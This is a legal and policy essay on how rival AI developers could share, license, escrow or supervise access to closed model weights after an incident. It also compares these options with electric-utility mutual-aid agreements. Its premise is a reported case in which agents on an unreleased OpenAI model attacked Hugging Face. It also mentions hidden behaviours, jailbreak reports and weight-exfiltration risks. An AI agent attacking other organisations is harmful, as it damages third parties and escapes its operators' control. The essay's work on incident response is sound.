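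### What the owner of a model owns

Developers protect closed weights mainly as trade secrets. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and can't readily work it out, and if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. Closed weights fit this definition well because an outsider would need a comparable training run to produce anything similar. English and EU law use much the same test.

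Trade secret protection lasts only as long as the secrecy. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court said that an owner who reveals a trade secret to people with no duty of confidentiality loses its property right. If company A sent company B its weights during an attack with only a hurried request for help, B could later argue that it was free to use them. A could answer that the circumstances made it obvious that the weights were shared in confidence. Courts sometimes accept that argument, but A would be risking its most valuable asset by relying on it.

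A confidentiality agreement can also fail if staff don't follow it. In *Convolve v. Compaq* (2013), the engineering firm Convolve had shown hard-drive technology to Seagate under an agreement that protected spoken disclosures only if Convolve confirmed them in writing within 20 days. Convolve never did this for some of its alleged secrets, and a federal appeals court held that it had lost its rights in them. Engineers in an emergency will share files before doing the paperwork, so a weights contract should treat the files and everything made from them as confidential even without a label. The duty of confidentiality also shouldn't expire after three or five years, as it does in many standard agreements, because some American courts have treated the secret as lost once that period ends.

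Copyright would be a useful second protection, because it survives publication. But American copyright protects original human expression, not effort, and nobody at a developer chooses the value of any single weight. A developer could argue that its choices of data and training method shape the weights, as a photographer's choices shape a picture. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that a work needs a human author, but the case concerned a picture whose owner listed a machine as its only author. No American appeals court appears to have decided whether weights qualify. In Britain, a 1988 statute gives copyright in some computer-generated works to whoever arranged their creation. That might cover weights, but the government has consulted on abolishing the rule. A contract can license any copyright that exists, but it should rely on secrecy to protect the weights.

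Two leaks show why an owner can't count on getting a copy back. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them for anyone to download. In January 2024 a compressed version of a Mistral model appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked it. Mistral had watermarked that copy. A watermark can help identify the source of a leak, and the owner can then sue, but a court judgment can't remove all the copies people have already downloaded.

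### Ownership, permission and storage

Parties who talk about "transferring" a model may mean four quite different things:

- An **assignment** makes the recipient the owner. The developer would need permission to keep using its own model, so an assignment hardly ever suits a safety purpose.
- A **licence** leaves ownership where it was and permits stated uses.
- **Custody** means that the recipient stores or runs a copy on the owner's behalf, with no right to use it for itself.
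- **Escrow** puts a copy with a neutral holder, who releases it to the recipient if an agreed event occurs.

The file may be identical in all four cases, and one company can hold it both as a cloud host serving the owner's customers and as a licensee building its own products. The contract therefore has to state what the recipient may do with the copy as well as where it will be.

### What hosts and investors already hold

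Microsoft has the best-documented rights to another developer's weights. It trains its own models and has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI. According to terms the companies published in October 2025, Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. Its rights to "research IP", OpenAI's confidential development methods, were to end in 2030 or when an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had built AGI, whichever came first. Research IP included models meant only for internal use but otherwise excluded weights, so Microsoft's rights to the weights of released models last until 2032.

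The companies amended the deal in April 2026, keeping the 2032 date but making the licence non-exclusive. Before that, OpenAI might have needed Microsoft's consent to license weights to Anthropic, even for a safety investigation. That obstacle now seems to be gone, but the published summaries leave out most of the contract and may omit other restrictions. It's also unclear from them whether Microsoft may run safety experiments on the weights. A rival couldn't easily copy the deal, because Microsoft got its rights by providing money and computing power over several years.

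Other developers have licensed their models to competitors for money. In March 2024 Microsoft reportedly agreed to pay Inflection AI about $650 million, mostly for a non-exclusive licence to its models, and hired most of its staff. Google made a similar deal with Character.AI that August. Both sellers were losing their founders and giving up on building the largest models, so sharing their weights with a competitor was much less risky for them than it would be for OpenAI or Anthropic.

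Anthropic's models run on clouds owned by companies that build competing models. Amazon, for example, sells access to Claude through its Bedrock service, alongside its Nova models. According to Amazon's documentation, a model's developer delivers it to Amazon, which copies it into accounts run by the Bedrock team. The developer can't access those accounts. Amazon designed the arrangement to keep customers' prompts away from developers like Anthropic, but it also gives a competitor custody of Claude in accounts Anthropic can't inspect directly.

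Google, which makes Gemini, also sells Claude through its cloud. Microsoft began selling Claude through its Foundry service in November 2025. According to Anthropic's documentation at the time, Claude ran on Anthropic's infrastructure while Microsoft handled access and billing, so a rival can evidently sell a model without holding its weights.

Public documents from companies that host Claude describe a right to run it for customers. They don't mention a right to study the weights or train on them, and the contracts aren't public. A host should assume it has no such right unless its contract grants one. If agents running on Claude attacked Amazon, Amazon might have the weights in its own data centre and still need Anthropic's permission to examine them. A clause allowing the host and Anthropic to investigate together using the hosted copy would be worth adding to any such contract, because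 nobody would have to move the weights.

### What the owner must clear before it signs

A developer that wants to let another developer examine an unreleased model after an attack may lack permission to share the model, even if it owns it.

A should first check what it has promised investors and partners. An exclusive licence may forbid the transfer, and other agreements may require consent or notice. A's cloud contracts may restrict where it can run the host's software or who can access the machines. If A has tuned a version of the model on a customer's private documents, it should send the version from before that training.

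Training-data licences are harder to check, because a developer may have hundreds. A publisher that lets A train on its archive may have limited the licence to A's own models or barred A from passing on anything derived from the archive. Copyright may restrict the transfer even without such a term. In *GEMA v. OpenAI* (November 2025), a Munich court held that models which had memorised song lyrics contained copies of them. If that is right, copying the weights copies the lyrics too. In the same month, the English High Court held in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that an image model's weights were not an infringing copy, because they didn't store the pictures used in training. Higher courts could depart from either ruling, so A should look for later decisions.

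European data-protection regulators were similarly cautious in 2024, when they advised that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. A may therefore need a legal basis for sending the weights as well as any logs.

The transfer also has to fit A's security promises. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer. A transfer that A's board approves is authorised, but if the framework promises that only A's own staff can access the weights, giving B a copy would break that promise. A should amend the framework first and publish the change, as the statute requires.

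### The American export rules for closed weights

As of early December 2026, the United States no longer has a licence requirement written specifically for closed weights. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required licences to export both advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced models, according to a decision by Congress's audit office, the GAO. The rule put the weights in a new category on the control list, 4E091.

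The category covered closed models that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*. It excluded published weights and closed models less powerful than the strongest published ones. A company needed a licence to send covered weights to any country, and the government would by default refuse licences for countries outside a short list of allies. A companion rule extended the controls to weights that foreign companies had trained on certain American chips.

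The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but the text stayed in the regulations for another year and a half. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* warned in July 2026 that officials could revive the controls on weights without notice. That warning is now out of date because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the rule, effective November 19. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports the removal of 4E091, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the companion rule for foreign-trained weights was also removed. The new rule is interim and open for comment until January 19, 2027, so it could still change.

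Closed weights are still subject to US export controls, because the Export Administration Regulations also cover most American commercial technology that has no category of its own. A company usually needs a licence for such technology only if the destination is under embargo, the recipient is on a restricted list, or the company knows of a prohibited use such as weapons development. On that basis, OpenAI would probably not need a licence to transfer weights to Mistral in France. It would need one to transfer them to Zhipu AI, the developer of GLM-5.2, because the Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List of restricted companies in January 2025. Lists change, so the owner of the weights should check the recipient and its parent companies on the day of the transfer.

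The new chip rules can indirectly restrict transfers of weights to Chinese developers. They require a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that gives companies headquartered in China more computing power than about 760 Nvidia H100 chips provide. According to Holland & Knight, computing power used by a non-Chinese customer that provides models to a Chinese company can also count towards this limit. An American developer that shared weights with a Chinese company from an overseas data centre could therefore create licensing problems for the companies supplying its chips. Under an earlier rule, from January 2026, the conditions for selling some Nvidia chips to China included promises by cloud companies not to transfer weights trained on those chips, according to the National Law Review.

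China may add restrictions of its own. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the Ministry of Commerce proposed in October to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, and that "world-leading" language models might also face limits on overseas deployment. Alibaba has already released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights. A Western developer might need the Chinese government's approval to get closed weights from a Chinese developer.

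#### A letter can change the rules overnight

The government can also require a licence by writing privately to one company. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic such a letter, requiring a licence before any foreign person could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. In response, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* calls the letter the first known American use of export controls of this kind. The official in charge of the bureau later told Congress that the letter had needed no review by other agencies (S&P Global, 2026).

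A second letter, on June 26, let listed trusted organisations use Mythos 5. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, notes that the letter also exempted those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Commerce withdrew the licence requirement for both models on June 30, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

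The November rule does not rule out another such letter. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also adds a provision for notifying individual companies. A weights contract should provide for such a letter. It could require the recipient to seal its copy within hours of a notice and the owner to apply promptly for a licence, and it could excuse both sides for the delay. Otherwise the recipient may have to break either the contract or the law.

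#### When an employee's access counts as an export

Sharing model weights can count as an export even if the weights never leave the building. If a company in the United States releases controlled technology to a foreign person, the regulations treat this as an export, called a "deemed export", to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. American citizens, permanent residents and people with refugee status or asylum don't count as foreign persons, but an engineer on a temporary work visa does.

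Someone who receives the weights has probably received the technology itself, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* But someone who only sends prompts to a hosted model never sees the weights, and the bureau has said that merely potential access to technology isn't a release. The government could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by distillation. The essay finds this unconvincing because the regulations don't treat giving a foreign employee a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer could reverse-engineer the source code from it. No court appears to have settled the question.

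The nationality of B's engineers probably matters much less if they can only query a locked copy than if they can open the files. Access to the model's internal signals falls somewhere in between, and B should get advice before giving it to a foreign researcher whose country needs a licence. Closed weights currently have no general licence requirement, so most nationalities raise no difficulty, but a citizen of an embargoed country may, and a new letter could widen the restriction.

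A shouldn't restrict work on the model to American citizens. A federal law against employment discrimination protects permanent residents who recently qualified for citizenship, refugees and others, and the Justice Department has penalised companies that went beyond what export rules required. B should exclude only people who would need a licence and don't have one. EU and British controls generally apply when technology crosses a border, so showing it to a foreign employee within the country isn't usually an export.

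### Four ways to give a rival access

The recipient should choose an arrangement based on its task. Reading attack logs requires a capable model but not the attacking model's weights. Some investigations need weights, such as searching a model's internals for a hidden behaviour or testing whether retraining easily removes its refusals.

| Arrangement | Safety tasks it permits | Risk that remains |
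|---|---|---|
| Full copy on B's machines | Any test, including retraining; defensive work even if A is offline | B, or a thief, can keep the copy, change it or compete with it |
| Copy in a locked environment on B's premises | Running the exact model on B's confidential data; internal measurements that A's software allows | B has the hardware and might break the lock; A might withhold the key |
| Escrow with a release condition | None before release; preserves a model for investigators or keeps it available if A fails | The holder is another target; the parties may dispute the condition; after release, the same risk as a full copy |
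| Supervised access on A's machines | Most tests and internal studies, including retraining of temporary copies | A sees B's methods and can stop the work; B's staff remember what they learn |

#### Full copy

Only a full copy lets B keep working without A's cooperation. That independence matters most to a defender during an attack, but a defender can get it from an open-weight model without asking a rival. For an investigation, A can usually run B's experiments instead of sending a copy. A full copy makes more sense for an old model, or one A plans to publish within weeks, because A has less to lose.

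#### Locked copy

A locked copy relies on what chip makers call confidential computing. A sends the weights encrypted. Before the receiving machine can decrypt them, its processor sends A's key server a signed report of which software is running. If the report matches the software A approved, the server releases the key into protected memory, where the machine's administrators aren't supposed to be able to read it.

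The owner can also restrict the machine's outgoing connection. A model the size of GLM-5.2 takes up about 1.5 terabytes, or 12 trillion bits. An ordinary data-centre link of 10 gigabits per second could carry it away in 20 minutes. A link limited to 10 megabits per second would need

12,000,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 1,200,000 seconds,

or about two weeks, which gives A time to notice. The limit would barely affect B's work, because the model's answers are small.

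But B physically controls the machine, and confidential computing is weakest against someone with physical access. In October 2025 researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing under $1,000 to read secrets from protected Intel and AMD systems by tapping the connection to their memory. A would do better to put the machine in a neutral data centre, with cameras and seals, and let B send its data there.

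#### Escrow

Software companies have used escrow for decades: a third party holds a small supplier's source code and releases it to a customer that depends on it if the supplier fails. For a model, the deposit should include the code that runs the weights, the tokenizer (which turns text into numbers the model can process), the safeguards, and instructions, along with the weights themselves. The holder should load everything on a clean machine and confirm that the model gives the expected answers, since a corrupted or wrong file might otherwise go unnoticed for years.

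The holder needs security as good as the developer's, which few traditional escrow companies can offer. One remedy is to encrypt the deposit and split the key so that no single organisation can open it. This encryption can also help with export rules. Sending or storing technology with strong end-to-end encryption generally doesn't count as an export, provided the company doesn't deliberately store it in an arms-embargoed country or Russia. Giving a foreign recipient the key, however, would count as an export.

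A release condition should be something the holder can check without judging a dispute, such as "when A's defensive service has been unavailable to B for 48 hours, confirmed by the monitoring company in Schedule 2." For an investigation, the condition could be a signed decision by a named expert. A condition such as "when safety requires it" would leave the holder to decide between two large companies.

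Escrow could also preserve evidence for investigating an incident. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. A copy held by a neutral party could outlast the company, and it would let investigators confirm that the model they are examining is the one involved in the incident.

#### Supervised access

Unlike ordinary evaluation access, supervised access lets B's researchers work with the weights through tools on A's machines, but they can't take the weights away. The nearest example is OpenAI's agreement to let Goodfire's researchers analyse its models during training, though Goodfire doesn't compete with OpenAI. If A worries about giving B's researchers this access, B's researchers could write the experiments and let an independent researcher run them. Supervised access is the best of the four arrangements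 for most investigations, because it allows nearly all the same work as a full copy and A can end it without having to recover anything. It works badly if A obstructs the investigation, in which case a deposit made in advance is safer for B.

### The clauses a weights contract needs

Suppose developer A's model has attacked developer B, and A agrees to put a locked copy of the model in a neutral data centre for 30 days so that B can find out why it attacked.

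The contract should identify the copy by version and by hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. The same terms should cover anything B makes from the weights, because a compressed or retrained model is still largely the same model, and even a small add-on file may reveal something about A's design. The parties should agree that A owns these derived files and that B may keep only its written findings.

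B may use the copy to reproduce the attack, look for its cause and design defences. The limits on training and commercial use that suit evaluation access are also appropriate here, as is a ban on copying the architecture. The contract must also expressly ban reverse engineering beyond the investigation, because trade secret law otherwise allows people to reverse engineer something they lawfully hold.

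A should approve each person who enters the environment, and two people should have to be present for any change to its settings. The environment should keep logs that neither company can edit. If B suspects a leak, it should have to tell A within an hour, because someone could copy the weights many times in a day.

At the end of the 30 days, the data centre can destroy the encryption key and give A a signed record of this. That is more convincing than a promise to delete files, but it doesn't show that no one had already taken a copy. The duties on secrecy and use therefore have to continue after the contract ends.

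Contracts usually cap liability at an amount tied to the fees paid. That would undermine all these promises, because if B got access for free, it could leak a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train and owe nothing. The parties could set a much higher cap for leaks and deliberate misuse, backed by insurance. They could also agree in advance on the sum B would owe for a breach, but an American court will enforce it only if it was a reasonable estimate of the loss, and an English court may refuse to enforce it if it is out of all proportion to A's legitimate interest. A will also want the right to ask a court for an immediate order to stop B from using or spreading the weights.

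### If one of the companies goes bankrupt

A licence to use a model can lose much of its value when the developer goes bankrupt. Under section 365 of the US Bankruptcy Code, a bankrupt company or its trustee can reject a contract that both sides are still performing. Rejection counts as a breach, so the other side can claim damages, but it may recover only a fraction of them.

Congress protected licensees in 1988, after a court let a bankrupt company end a customer's right to use a metal-coating technology. Under section 365(n), a licensee of intellectual property, which includes trade secrets, can keep its rights for the rest of the licence if it keeps paying any royalties due. The licensee can also enforce a related escrow agreement, but it can't make the bankrupt company provide updates, support or other services.

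That limit affects the four arrangements differently. If B already has a full copy, it can keep using it. If B has an escrow deposit, it can request the release the contract provides for. But supervised access requires A to run machines and employ staff, and section 365(n) doesn't oblige A to do either. A locked copy may also stop working if A's key server shuts down, so B should have the neutral data centre hold a spare key.

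The licence should state that the weights are intellectual property under section 365(n), and it should list royalties separately from support fees so that B can stop paying for support it no longer receives. B's licence should begin when the contract is signed, even if B can't get the file until later, because American courts generally won't enforce a right that arises only because the owner went bankrupt. B also needs to watch for a sale of the model, because courts have sometimes let a buyer take property free of other people's rights when those people failed to object in time.

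The recipient's bankruptcy worries the owner more, since B's creditors may want the weights sold. A can't just take its copy back, because a bankruptcy filing automatically stops most attempts to recover property or cancel contracts. A clause that ends the licence on bankruptcy is also often unenforceable. An exception covers contracts that the law doesn't allow a company to transfer without the other side's consent. Courts have applied this exception to patent and copyright licences, but they have said less about trade secrets. A should therefore describe the licence as personal to B, explain that it depends on B's security, and allow termination for events that come before bankruptcy, such as the loss of B's security team. Even if A controls the decryption key, it should get the court's permission before using the key to shut B out.

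English law has no equivalent of section 365(n). A liquidator can disclaim an unprofitable contract, leaving the recipient to claim damages as an unsecured creditor. A recipient under English law therefore has more reason to insist on escrow, with a release condition that takes effect before formal insolvency begins, such as two missed maintenance deadlines or 48 hours without service.

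## Mutual assistance agreements in other industries

American electric utilities regularly lend each other people and equipment in emergencies on terms agreed beforehand, and so do state governments. Utilities send repair crews under agreements organised by the Edison Electric Institute (EEI), the trade association of investor-owned utilities. They also offer each other security experts through the Cyber Mutual Assistance programme, and about 50 utilities have promised to sell each other spare transformers through the Spare Transformer Equipment Program (STEP). States send National Guard troops, medics and other staff under the Emergency Management Assistance Compact (EMAC).

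| | Utility crews | EMAC | Cyber Mutual Assistance | STEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to respond | None | States "shall" provide resources, with a broad exception | None | Must sell a transformer committed to the programme |
| Trigger | A utility asks for help restoring service | A governor declares an emergency and asks | A member asks for help with a cyber emergency | A terrorist attack disables a substation and the federal government declares an emergency |
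| Payment | The requester pays all costs | The requester pays costs unless the helper waives them | Mostly left to the two companies | Book value or replacement cost, plus removal, transport and tax |
| Liability | The requester covers most claims | Helpers aren't liable for acts in good faith | Mostly left to the two companies, apart from secrecy | Capped at 150% of the transformer's price |
| Right to refuse | Complete | As far as a state needs to protect itself | Complete | Three listed grounds |

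### Crews, state resources and security experts

A utility that signs the crew agreement accepts the terms that will apply if it sends workers, but doesn't promise to send any. According to the Edison Electric Institute, the company asking for help reimburses all the helper's costs, the helper keeps auditable records, and any company may withdraw at any time. Under the principles that accompany the agreement, the requester also pays if a visiting crew injures someone or damages property, unless the crew was grossly negligent or did it deliberately. Utilities therefore don't have to negotiate price or liability when a request arrives. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, about 67,000 workers, some of them from California and Canada, restored power in the north-east.

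The Emergency Management Assistance Compact (EMAC) contains a firmer promise. Congress approved it in 1996, and every state has since enacted it. Once a governor has declared an emergency, the state can ask another for help by telephone, as long as it confirms the request in writing within 30 days. The other state "shall" make its resources available, but it may withhold whatever it needs for its own reasonable protection. That exception is so wide that states treat the help as voluntary in practice. For example, a governor who expects a wildfire next week can keep the state's fire engines at home, and it would be hard to prove that they weren't needed there.

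The Emergency Management Assistance Compact between US states mainly removes legal obstacles to helping. A nurse's licence from one state counts in the state requesting help, and visiting staff are treated as agents of the requesting state if someone sues over their work. They aren't liable for what they do in good faith, unless they are reckless or grossly negligent. For each mission, the two states also sign a form listing the people, equipment, dates and estimated cost, which becomes a separate contract. States sent more than 60,000 people this way after Hurricanes Katrina and Rita in 2005.

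The Cyber Mutual Assistance programme is closest in subject to what AI developers would need. A council of utility executives set it up in 2016, after hackers cut off power in parts of Ukraine. To join, a company signs a confidentiality agreement and names a coordinator who can take requests. Members may refuse any request, but those that help are bound by limits on how they use the information they see. The Frontier Model Forum agreement similarly restricts the use of shared information without requiring anyone to share it.

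### The Spare Transformer Equipment Program

Large transformers change the voltage of electricity so that it can travel long distances. They can weigh hundreds of tons, cost up to about $10 million and take years to replace, and manufacturers often build them to order. The United States imported more than 80% of the large transformers it used in 2019, according to GAO's *Electricity Grid* (2023). One utility paid over $400,000 to move a transformer 275 miles.

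After the September 11, 2001 attacks, utilities began to plan for an attack that destroyed several substations at once. Representatives of more than 50 companies spent six months negotiating the Spare Transformer Sharing Agreement, a contract dated March 15, 2006. PECO Energy Company (2006), a Philadelphia utility, filed the full text with its state regulator, and the terms show how much detail a binding promise of help needs.

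#### The trigger

A STEP member can demand a transformer only if deliberate, documented terrorism has destroyed a transmission substation or disabled it for a long time, and the President has declared a national emergency as a result. Members later agreed to accept a "grid security emergency" in place of a national emergency, according to the New York Public Service Commission's *Order Approving Future Transfers of Spare Transformers* (2025). The government can declare a grid security emergency over a solar storm as well as an attack, but members can still demand a transformer only after terrorism.

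The second condition prevents arguments between buyer and seller, because nobody can seriously dispute whether the President has signed a declaration. It also excludes most of the emergencies utilities face. In December 2022, an attack on two substations in North Carolina left about 45,000 customers without power. The President declared no emergency, so the substations' owner had no right to anyone else's transformer. A hurricane wouldn't give a utility that right either.

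The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states, encouraged the members to cover more emergencies when it approved the programme in its *Order on Application for Blanket Authorization for Transfers of Jurisdictional Facilities* (2006). NEMA's *Increasing on shore on hand supply of transmission equipment* (2018) still listed the terrorism requirement as a limitation. NEMA represents equipment manufacturers, which would gain if utilities bought more spares, but its description of the requirement was accurate. Every member must sign any change to the requirement, which probably helps explain why it has remained so narrow. Two later programmes, RESTORE and Grid Assurance, also cover natural disasters.

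#### What each member must hold

Members join by voltage class, because a transformer built for one voltage usually can't replace one built for another. In each class, a committee calculates how much spare capacity the group needs, measured in megavolt-amperes (MVA). It asks each member how much capacity they would need to restore their system after losing five substations. It then takes the largest answer and adds the spare capacity that the member who gave it already has available to share.

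The committee divides this total among the members, giving equal weight to each one's share of the group's needs and its share of the transformers in use. Suppose three utilities would need 1,000, 600 and 400 MVA and have 4,000, 4,000 and 2,000 MVA in use. If the first has 500 MVA of spares, the pool must hold 1,500 MVA. The first utility has 50% of the need and 40% of the capacity in use, so it must commit

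1,500 × (50% + 40%) ÷ 2 = 675 MVA.

The other two must commit 525 and 300 MVA, which together is enough to restore the neediest member but not all three at once. Pooling is cheaper because it doesn't have to cover every member at once. The first members expected to buy only 21 to 31 more transformers in total, for $50 million to $75 million.

Each member must keep its committed transformers complete and ready to ship within ten days. It may use one itself, or give one to another utility after a storm, but must replace it within 18 months. Every June a senior officer certifies that the company has complied. A member can leave a class only after two years' notice, so the others have time to buy replacements.

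#### How a member claims a transformer

An attacked utility first has to use its own spares. If they aren't enough, it can choose any transformer in the same class that another member has committed and send the owner a call notice. It can give this notice by telephone if the attack has cut off other means of communication. It must certify that it has kept its own obligations under the agreement, so a member that failed to buy its share of spares can't draw on everyone else's.

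The seller has one day to object and can do so on only three grounds: the buyer hasn't met the conditions, the seller is dealing with an attack or other serious loss of its own, or the call is unfair because the seller has received several calls while other members have received none. A committee of 11 chief executives or other senior officers considers the objection. If the committee proposes nothing within three business days, or either side rejects its proposal, the dispute can go to court.

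Setting the price can't delay delivery. Within three days the seller estimates the price, using either the transformer's book value or the cost of a replacement, plus taxes and the seller's own costs. The buyer pays the estimate, and the two sides then have months to dispute the exact figure. The buyer takes the transformer as is, but the seller guarantees that it owns the transformer and has maintained it.

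If a seller still refuses, the buyer can ask a court for specific performance, an order to hand over the transformer. The court can still decline, but the members agreed in advance that each transformer is unique and that damages might not be an adequate remedy, so a seller would find it difficult to argue the opposite. Without such an order, a rich seller could choose to pay damages and keep its spare. For a $10 million transformer, it would owe at most $15 million, and nothing for the buyer's lost profits, however long the blackout lasted.

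#### Approval in advance

Utilities need FERC's approval to transfer parts of the grid worth more than $10 million, and many states require their own approval. In New York this usually takes at least 90 to 120 days. The members therefore asked regulators to approve future transfers before anyone knew who would sell what to whom.

FERC agreed in September 2006, two months after the application. It found that the sales wouldn't harm competition, raise rates unduly or weaken regulation, and that a company acted prudently by joining. Each company has to report a sale within 30 days and again within six months, once the price is final. It also has to apply separately to recover the cost from customers. New York set similar conditions in 2025 for two more utilities and requires them to report any call notice within 48 hours.

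The binding duty made approval easier. FERC approved only the sales the agreement requires and told the members to apply again if they wanted to include voluntary ones. It was less worried about favouritism between sister companies because a seller can't choose its buyer and the contract limits the price. By contrast, the industry's voluntary database of spare equipment had no advance approval, so a transfer arranged through it might need permission during an emergency, according to a Department of Energy assessment (2017).

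#### The record of use

No public account appears to describe a member claiming a transformer under STEP. Edison Electric Institute's *Spare Equipment and Grid Resilience Programs* reports that members meet regularly and run drills, and describes their "legally enforceable rights", but mentions no sale. Neither GAO nor the New York commission mentions one. This isn't surprising, since a claim requires both a terrorist attack and a federal declaration.

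Membership has nevertheless grown, from 43 in 2006 to 57 in March 2023. Joining costs little for a company that already owns spares. The 2025 dues for the New York utilities' whole corporate group were $8,500, which a sister company in Connecticut had already paid. That company had also committed enough transformers to cover the New York utilities. The original members estimated that they would hold 71 to 105 spares together. STEP therefore shows that companies will sign, and regulators will approve, a contract that deals with competing demands for a scarce asset. It remains unknown whether a chief executive who feared a second attack would ship the company's only spare.

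### The case for cooperation without enforceable duties

Electric utilities send tens of thousands of line workers to help other utilities with storm damage, although no contract obliges them to. They recover their costs and can expect help when the next storm hits their own area. A utility that always refused would soon become known for it. GAO found that smaller utilities often skip the formal equipment programmes and rely on mutual aid agreements or informal arrangements with their neighbours.

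Stewart Macaulay, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin, found similar behaviour in ordinary business. He interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms for *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (1963). Many had planned their deals carelessly by a lawyer's standards. One packaging manufacturer checked its orders from several days in each of four years and found that 60% to 75% had produced no contract or no agreement on terms, even though it couldn't resell boxes printed with a customer's design.

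The deals mostly worked anyway. When something went wrong, people phoned each other and settled it, often without looking at the contract, and they rarely sued. Macaulay explained this by two widely shared norms, that a company should keep its commitments and should stand behind its product. The companies also wanted further orders, and their staff knew each other. A supplier that cheated one customer risked losing others who heard about it.

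Macaulay also found that detailed contracts can do harm. Insisting on them suggests distrust and may turn a joint effort into "an antagonistic horse trade", in which each side does only what the document requires. This could discourage people from sharing safety information. An engineer who would happily call a counterpart about a strange result may stay silent if a lawyer has to decide whether the call counts as formal notice. A voluntary arrangement can also start while the companies are still negotiating what a binding one should cover.

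But the businessmen Macaulay studied planned carefully when a failure would be expensive or the deal was complicated, and they were more willing to sue when a relationship was ending anyway. The study was small, and Macaulay called it preliminary. Most of its companies were buyers and sellers that needed each other's business.

Electric utilities lend crews voluntarily but have bound themselves by contract to sell each other transformers. According to PECO, the transformer agreement commits its members before an emergency happens and doesn't leave them to volunteer help afterwards. A utility that lends a crew gets it back after a week or two, but one that sells its only spare transformer may be exposed for years. Members also save money by owning fewer spares, which would be rash if they relied on goodwill rather than a contractual right to each other's.

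### Would goodwill be enough among AI developers?

Most utilities don't compete for the same households, so a Georgia company loses no customers by restoring power in Florida. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do compete for customers and researchers, so a developer that helps a rival recover quickly from a failure may miss out on sales. Amazon and Google do have the kind of relationship with Anthropic that Macaulay studied, since they sell Claude through their clouds and would lose revenue by falling out with Anthropic. All developers also share an interest in avoiding a disaster that would bring severe regulation. But each would benefit from avoiding one whether or not it helped, which gives it a reason to leave the work to others.

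Because there are only a handful of AI developers, their safety researchers can know each other personally, and everyone would soon hear if one company refused an urgent request. But the small number also leaves a victim with fewer companies to ask for help. An attacked utility can try another member if its first call fails, whereas when one developer's agents attack another company, only that developer has the full logs. That developer also has the most to fear from a lawsuit, so the victim would be relying on the goodwill of the company least likely to offer it. OpenAI did contact Hugging Face promptly in July 2026 once it had found the credentials, but that is only one case.

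AI developers can also hide a refusal to help more easily than utilities can. A utility can see that no trucks have arrived, but a developer can't retaliate against a rival that found a jailbreak three months ago and kept quiet, because it doesn't know about the discovery. STEP addresses this problem with yearly certificates and a confidential list of every member's spares. Developers have no comparable way to list flaws they haven't disclosed.

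A developer that sends a jailbreak report keeps its own copy, unlike a utility that sells a transformer. Suppose sending a report costs a developer $100,000 in staff time and lost advantage, and the reports it gets from others are worth $50,000 a month. If withholding the report would get the developer excluded, sending it is worth the cost as long as the exchange lasts more than two further months. The developer then has a reason to share even without a contract, provided the others can detect withholding.

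The calculation reverses for model weights, because a rival that has a copy no longer depends on the owner. If the weights are worth $1 billion, recovering their loss at the same $50,000 a month would take more than 1,600 years. The threat of exclusion from future exchanges is far too weak to deter a dishonest recipient, so an owner would need enforceable limits and physical controls before sharing them. Evaluation access falls in between. OpenAI and Anthropic exchanged access once in 2025, largely on goodwill, and the host could revoke the key at any time.

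Reciprocity also depends on companies expecting to deal with each other for a long time. Hurricanes come every year, and utilities expect to be neighbours for decades. Rivals would most need an AI developer's warnings when it believes it is months from a decisive lead, but at that point it has much less reason to care whether they will help it next year.

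## Drafting a standing agreement and enforcing it

A developer that can't count on a rival's goodwill needs a standing agreement, signed before any emergency. OpenAI and Anthropic may have come close to one for testing each other's models. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* revealed the talks in September 2026. Lawyers were finalising a legally binding contract earlier in the year, according to the South Korean broadcaster SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*. A person familiar with the talks said it was unclear whether the companies had concluded the contract before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Both companies declined to comment. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* describes the negotiations as continuing, but "neared" in The Information's headline suggests they had stopped.

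Under the draft, each company would have given the other API access to its commercial models and promised not to keep the other's data. 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* adds that the draft left out unreleased models. Most of the agents in the July attack ran on an unreleased model, so Anthropic couldn't have used such a contract to examine that model. The data promise would also need careful wording, because a tester that deletes every transcript can't prove what it found.

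### Two signatories, many, or a membership body

Two companies can usually agree faster than ten, and they can fit the deadlines and security rules to each other's systems. But the number of bilateral contracts grows quickly as more companies join. The six companies that signed the White House Accord would need 15 contracts to cover every pair, and ten companies would need 45. In a group of ten, a developer that found a jailbreak affecting everyone might have to send nine notices, each with a different deadline.

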